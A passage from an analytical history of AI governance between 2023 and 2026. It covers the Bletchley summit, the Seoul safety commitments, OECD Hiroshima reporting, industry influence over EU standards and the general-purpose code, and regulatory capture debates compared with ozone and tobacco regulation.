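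It is reasonable to see this as a government getting expertise it badly needed. According to the taskforce's first progress report, the responsible department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when Hogarth arrived. Few people outside the companies and the groups around them had tested the largest models, so officials could hardly have recruited a team in one summer without drawing on that circle. Hinton and Bengio had also made their reputations long before the donors took an interest in AI.

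But the same facts support the complaint that a narrow network gained privileged access. Officials hired people who already thought catastrophic risk was the main issue, and those people knew others who agreed. Specialists in workers' rights or discrimination in hiring software also had relevant expertise, but officials did not choose one to lead a £100 million taskforce.

Critics often went further and described the summit as industry capture, but the evidence for that is weaker. The Future of Life Institute had asked companies to stop their most valuable work, which an industry front would be unlikely to do. The movement did overlap with industry, since two of its main donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. Sunak later became a senior adviser to the company. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records one meeting with Anthropic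 while he was in office, at the roundtable of 24 May 2023, and finds no suggestion that he made decisions in expectation of the job. This finding does not address the more ordinary concern that a minister hears most from the people he may later work with.

### What governments agreed

On 1 November the countries at the summit endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short text published by the UK government. The declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrow systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It lists deliberate misuse and loss of control as sources of risk, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The countries said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. They agreed to build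 a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies suited to each country, and to meet again in 2024.

The evidence that safety advocates influenced this text is much stronger than the evidence that Asilomar influenced the OECD. Governments mention "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and "alignment" is the research field's own term for making an AI system do what people want. The timing is consistent with such influence, and people from the network worked in the team around the summit. Given Britain's own plan from March, the government is also unlikely to have reached the same priorities unaided. However, there is no record of who drafted the sentence.

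Advocates got only part of what they wanted. In a comment under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in the AI safety movement discuss their work, one reader gave the wording about a B+, noting that governments had stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover or human extinction. Governments also left out the pause, the moratorium and any licence or compulsory test. From the long list in the March letter, they adopted softened versions of testing and public support for research, which required little of them and were acceptable to companies.

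The Bletchley Declaration's soft terms also helped to bring in China, which signed alongside the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts China's participation as a gain because it gave rivals a common vocabulary. It also quotes an unnamed policymaker's view that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon, and that voluntary texts could help prepare for more ambitious ones.

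The second day was smaller and more concrete. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It does not list China or any civil society group. Those present agreed that risks from new models need rigorous assessment both before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place, a role the Declaration had not given them. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. The statement sets no penalty for companies that decline to cooperate, although CSIS reports that seven leading laboratories promised to let the new British institute test their next models before release.

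The summit's most durable results were Britain's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November. The British institute grew out of the taskforce, so the people Hogarth had recruited now had permanent jobs in government. Britain also commissioned a group led by Bengio to report on the state of the science, and this became the first version of the International AI Safety Report. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that South Korea and France would host the next summits, which committed them to continuing before anyone could judge the results. By late 2024, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and France had also set up safety institutes. China attended the Seoul summit of May 2024 but did not sign its declaration.

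### The groups left outside

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that he had missed an opportunity. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with the digital rights groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the International Trade Union Confederation. Their main complaints, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023) in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, were that the summit was a "closed door event" and that it concentrated on speculation about remote risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules.

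The signatories gave examples of current harms, such as algorithms deciding that somebody loses a job, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, police forces using unreliable software to predict crime, and authoritarian governments tracking people by their faces. They also objected to the growing power of a few technology companies over small businesses and artists. They wanted affected communities to have an equal say, and argued that dealing with current harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

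Cori Crider, the director of Foxglove, a group that takes technology companies to court, said in The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023) that the summit ignored monopoly. Her example was Instagram, whose algorithm had shown harmful posts to Molly Russell, a teenager who died by suicide. Crider argued that Meta could get away with such failures because it faced little real competition. Her remedy would break up or restrain the large companies, whereas a testing regime works mainly through them. A government could easily adopt one of these norms while neglecting the other.

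The British government disputed the charge of exclusion. Its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the discussion "broad and inclusive", and a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's site refers to feedback from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. The listed participants included critics such as the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, as well as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. But the TUC's Kate Bell complained that unions had been denied proper representation. Formal engagement began only in early September, after the government had settled on frontier AI as the subject, so groups that wanted a different subject could comment on the agenda but had little chance of replacing it.

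The critics had some effect on the wording of the Declaration. In it, governments mention employment and housing, and recognise a need to address fairness, bias and privacy. However, they welcome other bodies' work on these issues and limit their own agenda to frontier risk. They do not mention market power. The critics had more success with the United States. In her London speech, Harris asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an older man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Washington could easily endorse both agendas, since neither text committed it to new duties.

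The letter's argument about speculative risks was its weakest. A risk is not speculative merely because companies talk about it, and a government can work on biased software and dangerous models at the same time. The complaint about who decides is harder to answer, because the second-day statement set out the shared responsibilities of governments and developers when only governments and developers were in the room.

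### Do international staff follow powerful states?

One national government organised the Bletchley summit. The Harvard political scientist Qi Liu has studied whether the same burst of attention also influenced the staff of international organisations. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* argues that staff act as entrepreneurs who take up new issues without waiting for orders, but only when their most powerful member state (the "major principal") has made the issue a priority, because that state's attention brings money, interesting work and secure careers.

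Liu analysed 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Postings describe a new recruit's tasks, and organisations write them for applicants rather than diplomats, so they should be a fairly honest record of the organisations' plans. Liu coded 3,106 postings by hand and used them to train a language model, which sorted the rest into 27 subjects. Liu then calculated how much of the average new job at each organisation concerned each subject.

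Liu estimated the effect of ChatGPT with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. If jobs in one group shifted towards AI by ten percentage points after ChatGPT, and jobs in a control group by three, the estimated effect would be seven points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. The control group was 24 organisations that Liu judged to be far from AI, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources. Liu divided the others according to whether their largest member economy had mentioned AI more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly.

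In organisations where the leading state had increased its attention, the share of work on AI and telecommunications rose by 23.7 points relative to the controls, a statistically significant result at the 95 per cent level. The other organisations showed no comparable rise. Liu also found that the effect was stronger where one state dominated the small group of leading members.

The pattern was similar for climate change. Around the Paris climate talks of 2015, organisations whose leading state had increased its attention to climate change shifted 27.5 points towards climate work. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, development organisations led by the United States moved about 26 points away from it. Across all American-led organisations, the fall was only 8.6 points and not statistically significant. To check whether states had paid for the changes, Liu examined 342,812 records of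 earmarked funding, money that donors reserve for a particular purpose. More climate funding in one year did not predict more climate jobs in the next.

Liu also conducted 14 interviews covering 11 organisations, 13 with staff and one with a country's representative. Current and former officials described managers who watched the main shareholders and tried to keep their organisation relevant. At the Caribbean Development Bank, for instance, many members and staff wanted more lending to private firms, but Canada was not interested and the idea made little progress. Staff can also go further than the leading state likes, as at the International Monetary Fund, where American officials repeatedly told the organisation to stop straying into climate policy.

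The AI estimate calls for more caution than the climate finding. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because there were so few AI jobs. Across all the organisations, AI alone made up well under one per cent of the work, so most of the 23.7 points probably reflects other digital jobs. The estimate is also surprisingly large. It is equivalent to nearly a quarter of new recruits switching entirely to AI and telecommunications, in a group that includes agencies with as little connection to the field as the European Fisheries Control Agency. When Liu dropped the control group and looked only at changes over time, the immediate jump was 27.8, 21.4 or 10.7 points, depending on the period. All three estimates are less than two standard errors from zero, so chance could plausibly explain them.

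The choice of groups matters even more. Nearly all of the 48 organisations with an interested leading state are European, and many are EU agencies. The EU was negotiating its AI Act and starting to enforce other digital laws at the time, which could explain the hiring without reference to powerful states. Liu got the same result after removing the European Commission, but those laws affect the agencies too. None of the interviews covers any of the 48 organisations. One of the supposedly distant controls is UNIDIR, the UN disarmament institute, which had been writing about autonomous weapons for years.

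Liu also made exceptions for the United States, China and Indonesia, coding them as not prioritising AI although all three had mentioned it in their speeches. Liu's reasons were that the United States preferred domestic and voluntary measures, China accepted only the UN as a forum, and Indonesia talked mainly about redistribution. As a result, the UN, the OECD and UNESCO count as organisations without an interested leader. Yet the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, set up a safety institute and led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. If Liu had coded the countries by their speeches, many American-led organisations that did not shift would have counted against the theory.

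Bletchley fits the theory only loosely. The summit had no permanent secretariat whose jobs Liu could count. British officials did expand their work on frontier AI once the prime minister cared about it, but responding to his priorities was part of their job. Researchers outside government had worked on the proposals for years without a powerful state's interest. A leading state's priorities may therefore explain when an organisation acts on an idea better than they explain where the idea comes from. The OECD is harder to reconcile with the word "only" in the theory, because its staff had built an AI observatory by 2020, well before heads of government were alarmed. However, Liu's test measures changes after ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about organisations that acted earlier.

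### Was the window too small?

A year after Bletchley, some people who shared the advocates' concerns thought the advocates had misused their opportunity. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that the policy window had been too small for the advocates' ambitions. He cited both defeats and fragile gains. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. Biden's order on AI was in danger after Trump's election. The European Union had passed its AI Act but used up much goodwill, and France had turned against safety measures. Only Britain seemed to be keeping its commitments.

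Leicht, who worked on AI policy at a think tank, blamed two features of the campaign. First, advocates asked governments to regulate dangers that did not yet exist. Companies faced costs immediately, while voters saw no benefit, and officials remembered the most frightening scenarios but not the caveats. When early tests found that models gave little help to people trying to make biological weapons, advocates who had stressed that risk lost credibility. Second, advocates acquired allies and enemies. In Europe they ended up defending a large law full of other groups' demands, and in California the fight over SB 1047 united opponents who would organise faster next time.

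He thought advocates should have concentrated on safety institutes, which built expertise, attracted less opposition and could give trusted advice at the next opportunity. He conceded that this strategy assumes risks will grow fairly smoothly. If AI became very dangerous without smaller accidents first, waiting for better evidence would be a mistake.

Later events support Leicht's account of how fragile the gains were. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that February, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names show that the institutes could not stay out of politics either. But unlike the order, both institutes survived a change of government and kept testing models, so the comparison still favours Leicht.

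California is evidence against Leicht's view. In September 2025, despite the opposition that had formed around SB 1047, the same governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The new law is much milder and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have. Advocates got a law by asking for less, as Leicht might have advised, but they might not have got even that without the first attempt. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models also began to apply in August 2025, despite Leicht's doubts about the law's reach.

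The harder problem for Leicht is that his preferred policy grew out of the campaign he criticises. Britain's institute began as a taskforce led by a man who had publicly called for a slower AI race, and Prime Minister Sunak gave it money and status while scientists were talking about extinction. A quieter campaign would have made fewer enemies, but it might also have left Sunak without a reason to hold a summit. Leicht's advice is better suited to a second opportunity, such as the one after the agent incidents of 2026, when the institutes already existed and advocates could cite actual events.

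## AI companies as parties to the rules, 2023 to 2026

The safety institutes that governments set up after Bletchley had money and some experts but no frontier models. Officials who wanted to test a model before its release had to ask the company that built it. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, the British and South Korean governments asked the companies themselves to sign commitments. Since then, many of the same companies have filed reports under a G7 code. They have also helped to write rules that they have to follow, by sending staff to the committees that write technical standards and by helping to shape the European Union's code for general-purpose models.

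In *Business Power in Global Governance* (2007), the political scientist Doris Fuchs distinguishes three kinds of corporate power: influence gained through lobbying and donations, structural power that comes from governments' need for investment, and the power to shape how people think about an issue. Companies in any large industry can have all three. Bargaining over rules changes in further ways when only a handful of companies build the leading models.

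### What concentration changes

Campaigners have fewer people to persuade when the parties to a rule are companies rather than states. A treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva needs the consent of 128 states, whereas a few chief executives could commit most frontier developers to a testing norm in an afternoon. Written safety policies spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The drawback is that a norm adopted through so few decisions is easy to reverse, because no parliament has to vote when a company changes its policy.

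The companies also hold most of the evidence. They know what a model learned from, what it did in internal tests and which safeguards users got around. In a brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, von Knebel points out that regulators struggle to hire people who could check this evidence, because companies pay more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

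Officials could learn more by testing the models, but the companies control access to them. Some were slow to provide the pre-release access they had promised at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three out of four developers had not yet given the British institute the agreed access. Cooperation improved later, and in November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of an Anthropic model. But an institute that depends on companies for voluntary access has a reason to avoid antagonizing them.

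Companies can also threaten to withhold investment or products. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that they seldom need to make the threat, since politicians already know that lost investment leads to lost jobs and votes. Some AI companies have made such threats anyway. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next model for handling images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The European market is too large for most developers to abandon, so a threat to withhold one product is more believable than a threat to leave.

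Companies can organise more easily than the public can. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and an invented example illustrates his argument. Suppose a testing rule would cost each of five developers $40 million in a year and would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $200 million, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that a $10 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 50 percentage points. The campaign would be worth $20 million to a single developer, half of the $40 million it would otherwise lose, so that developer would pay for all of it even if the other four paid nothing.

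A member of the public has only $10 at stake. Her donation would barely change the odds, and she would benefit from the rule whether or not she gave, so she and nearly everyone else give nothing. A hundred million people could match the companies' campaign with ten cents each, but somebody would have to collect the money. This also helps explain why the AI safety movement depended on a few rich donors, who could pay for a campaign without waiting for others.

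By Olson's logic, companies will act together only while their interests match. If one of the five already runs the tests, the rule might cost it $2 million and each of its rivals $40 million, so it might even lobby for the rule.

Some rules also work only if every developer follows them. If four companies stop their models from helping to design a dangerous virus and a fifth does not, anyone who wants that help will use the fifth company's model. The four have also paid for safeguards that may slow them down, so a careful company has a reason to make its promises conditional on what its rivals do. Reporting rules depend less on full participation, because each honest report adds to what the public knows even if other companies stay silent.

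### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek, which soon became China's best-known developer, was not among the signatories.

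Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how the company will keep its models below them. If a company cannot keep a model below these thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is stronger than anything governments had asked for at Bletchley. However, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and can change its approach if it explains why.

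This design originated outside government. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 already used thresholds and a promise to pause, and the company had developed the idea with the testing team at the Alignment Research Center. That team later became METR, an independent non-profit, and its founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the commitments in the British government's press release. Britain had also recommended the approach to companies before the Bletchley summit. There is therefore good evidence of influence in the wording, timing and access. Three of the largest developers had already written such policies for themselves, which helps to explain why the companies agreed.

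Many signatories missed the deadline. In February 2025, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had not kept every part of the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had still published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures out of twenty, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are included.

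The twelve published frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

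The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written down rather than what they did, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a vague framework.

Few outsiders can check what the companies do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, although Anthropic and G42 have committed to outside reviews. When the Future of Life Institute assessed progress in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), it relied partly on the companies' own answers to a survey. In its broader *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute again gave Anthropic the highest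 overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, two of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The institute is not a neutral judge, because it had campaigned for a pause in 2023.

Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a company pausing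 alone would leave the frontier to less careful developers. But the change also means that even the company with the highest score may not pause if its rivals are moving fast enough.

The Seoul commitments led towards binding law. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own published framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less, so lawmakers who rely on these frameworks probably also need to set minimum requirements for their contents.

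### The Hiroshima code becomes a reporting scheme

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023 listed eleven actions for AI developers but included no way to monitor them. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop one (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting*, 2024). OECD staff designed a questionnaire with experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and twenty organisations in ten countries tested it (CADE, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). The scheme opened in February 2025, and 19 organisations reported in the first round. The OECD launched a revised version in June 2026 (OECD, 2026).

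By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 35 of them that year. Ten of the 35 came from France (which held the G7 presidency), eight from Japan and seven from the United States. The scheme is open to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so the list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere reported in 2026. Google took part in the first round, and Amazon reported in October 2025. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia and DeepSeek are not on the list.

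DeepSeek's absence is not surprising, since China is not in the G7. Mistral's absence is more surprising because so many smaller French organisations took part. None of the three companies to which the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades in July 2026 has reported. This is a common weakness of voluntary reporting, which produces the most information about companies that are already willing to provide it.

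Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for Brookings, conclude from the first round that the process is useful inside and outside the companies. This is plausible because answering a questionnaire can force a company's engineers and lawyers to agree on what the company does. But the OECD does not review or verify the answers before publishing them. Its staff now run a scheme that depends on the companies' goodwill, and harder questions might reduce the number of reports.

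### Industry bodies and mixed bodies

The developers also have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following May. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members, and their fees pay for its work. Members share information about threats and publish technical reports on testing and safety frameworks. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research.

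The Forum's influence comes mainly from describing good practice. In Seoul, companies promised to take "emerging best practice" into account, and the Forum, which six of the largest developers fund, publishes some of the best-known guidance on what that practice is. The guidance may be very good, and few others have the experience to write it, but companies that help write a standard are unlikely to choose one they would fail.

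The Partnership on AI has a broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. Most of its partners are now universities, campaign groups, media organisations and other non-profits, while companies and foundations fund it. It has published detailed guidance on releasing large models. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes. Campaigners could take part in the Partnership, which did not include the state negotiators who excluded them in Strasbourg, but it cannot require its members to do anything.

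### Who writes the technical standards

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, leaves many details to technical standards. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be acceptable but does not define how much risk is acceptable. Private standards bodies in Europe write the detailed requirements at the European Commission's request. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

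The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify the members of the main committee, JTC 21, for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). The standards bodies do not publish a membership list, so researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part and added a few from other online sources. They found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities or think tanks and 13 from civil society.

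This count is incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts took part, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect some kinds of members to advertise their membership more than others, but consultants have more reason than most to do so, since it may bring them clients. Without the consultancies, corporations made up 38 per cent of the experts it found. Still, the main finding that industry held the majority does not depend on LinkedIn, because the Commission agreed with it and defended the majority as a feature of highly technical standards.

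Business is also heavily represented on the national committees, which choose the delegations that vote. Corporate Europe Observatory examined the few available membership lists and found that business held more than half the places in France and Britain, and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. The EU funds four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, to take part at European level, but they have no vote.

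A multinational can join several national committees through its local offices. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make similar points and then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". According to the group, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. Delegation leaders have to present the position agreed by their national committee rather than their employer's, but they can influence that position while the committee is discussing it.

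The best evidence that companies affected the content concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it, according to an expert who worked on both committees. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the European editor. But the standard mainly covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies did not get the text they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

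Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected companies of causing delays on purpose but could not prove it. Late standards helped the companies either way. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission had cited missing standards as one reason for a delay.

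Governments could send more of their own experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes sending staff from the AI safety institutes, which have technical expertise and do not sell models. This would give other members someone able to challenge the companies' technical claims, though the companies would still have an advantage in numbers.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

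The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers can show that they meet these rules by following a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Academics and other independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted the code, so companies did not write it themselves.

Model developers had better access than other participants. They had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which others could not attend, and civil society had no equivalent. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed an interest in taking part and that the Commission received 430 written submissions, but these figures don't measure how much influence each participant had. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the developers would do the bulk of the work. That seems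 exaggerated given the chairs' role, but private meetings with the drafters are valuable.

The final code suited safety advocates better than human rights groups. Developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have more discretion over risks to fundamental rights. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilution that made human rights protections optional. Industry pressure may explain it, but so may the influence of drafters who cared most about catastrophic risk, and either could have produced the same text.

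The table compares the developers' positions on the code with their record on the two voluntary schemes. The sources are METR's list for Seoul, the OECD's list for Hiroshima and the Commission's first list of signatories for the code.

| Company | Seoul framework by late 2025 | Any Hiroshima report by November 2026 | EU code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
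| Meta | Yes | No | Refused |
| xAI | Yes | No | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | No | No | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | No | Not a signatory |

Six companies took part in every scheme, while the others joined selectively. Meta's refusal to sign the code matters less than its absence from the Hiroshima scheme, because a developer that rejects the code must still comply with the AI Act and show regulators how it does so. A law that applies to everyone who sells in a large market therefore makes the rules depend less on the cooperation of the least willing developer, although it cannot bind a company that is willing to stay out of that market.

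### Have the companies captured the rules?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as requiring both an outcome that goes against the public interest and a mechanism through which industry helped to cause it. Under this definition, neither a bad rule that companies did not influence nor a good rule that they lobbied for counts as capture.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States, in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which ones mattered. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, industry influence over academics in ten, and selective control of information in nine. Most interviewees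 worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and most did not think that companies had already captured American policy.

The study is a useful record of what well-placed people suspected. But the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and the table may have prompted some answers. The counts show how often experts named a mechanism, not how well it worked. The interviews also took place before any of the governments discussed were enforcing a law on general-purpose AI.

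Birhane and colleagues used news coverage instead. They divided capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 examples in 100 articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common categories concerned how companies frame the debate and how they avoid or contest existing laws. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their counts could not measure it, because journalists write more about conflict than about routine cooperation. Their definition is also broader than Wei's because it includes avoiding existing laws, and a company that breaks copyright law, for example, may do serious harm without influencing any regulator.

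The companies' case for involvement is partly practical. Developers know which tests work and which safeguards users can easily get around, and officials who write rules without developers' input may require useless measures. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Companies can also act faster than legislatures. The Seoul signatories accepted the idea of safety frameworks more than a year before California or the EU put it into law.

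The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that alarm about AI pushes lawmakers towards controls they do not understand, which industry lobbyists can then shape in their favour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that a central regulator would be at risk of capture, but says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts that other groups, including lawyers, universities and media companies, will use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

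The rules adopted so far support the fear of weak regulation more than the fear of rules that shut out small firms. The Seoul commitments and Hiroshima reports require little of a large developer, and the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply only to the most capable ones. But weak rules do not prove capture, because governments also want growth and fear falling behind China, and might have chosen mild rules without any lobbying.

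Companies have also disagreed in public, as Olson's logic would suggest. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while industry groups opposed it. The law required much that Anthropic already did, so it placed little new burden on the company and more on its less careful rivals. The law may still be good for the public, but officials should ask who gains when a company calls for regulation, including when its leaders are as prestigious as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026.

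### Ozone and tobacco

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for working with a concentrated industry. In the 1980s a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont made about a quarter. American producers resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 they accepted international limits, partly because they expected new American rules and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. In 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

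Producers then helped solve the problem. Industry engineers sat on the treaty's technical panels and advised governments on which uses could switch to other chemicals. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a producer that held out could lose customers. Almost every country has since joined, and nearly all CFC production has been phased out.

AI has about as many leading producers as CFCs did, and some of them would also prefer rules that bind their rivals. But DuPont earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the substitutes, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little else to sell if governments restrict advanced models. Scientists could also check compliance with the CFC rules without the companies' help. In 2018 they used air measurements to show that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase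 to eastern China. Outsiders have no comparable way to detect whether an AI developer skipped a safety test.

Governments took the opposite approach to tobacco. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, requires its members to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 refer to a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health. They advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary, to hold those meetings openly, and to keep industry employees out of national delegations. Governments had good reason to be suspicious, because internal documents released through American lawsuits had shown companies hiding what they knew and working to undermine the WHO. The AI Accountability Lab, where several of Birhane's co-authors work, recommends binding rules of this kind for contacts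 between governments and AI companies.

The comparison with tobacco fails because tobacco kills people who use it as intended, and governments want less of it sold, whereas they want AI used more, in medicine and many other fields. Health officials can also study smoking without a cigarette maker's help, but an AI regulator that refused to talk to developers would know much less about the most dangerous models. Complete separation would therefore protect the regulator's independence but make it less competent.

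Part of the tobacco approach could still work. Governments could disclose every meeting with developers and bar company employees from leading national delegations to standards committees, while requiring the companies to hand over test results and answer technical questions. Under such rules, Microsoft's engineers could explain to JTC 21 how a model behaves, but they could not lead Ireland's delegation, as one of the company's standards officers did.

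## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the call for red lines, 2025 to early 2026
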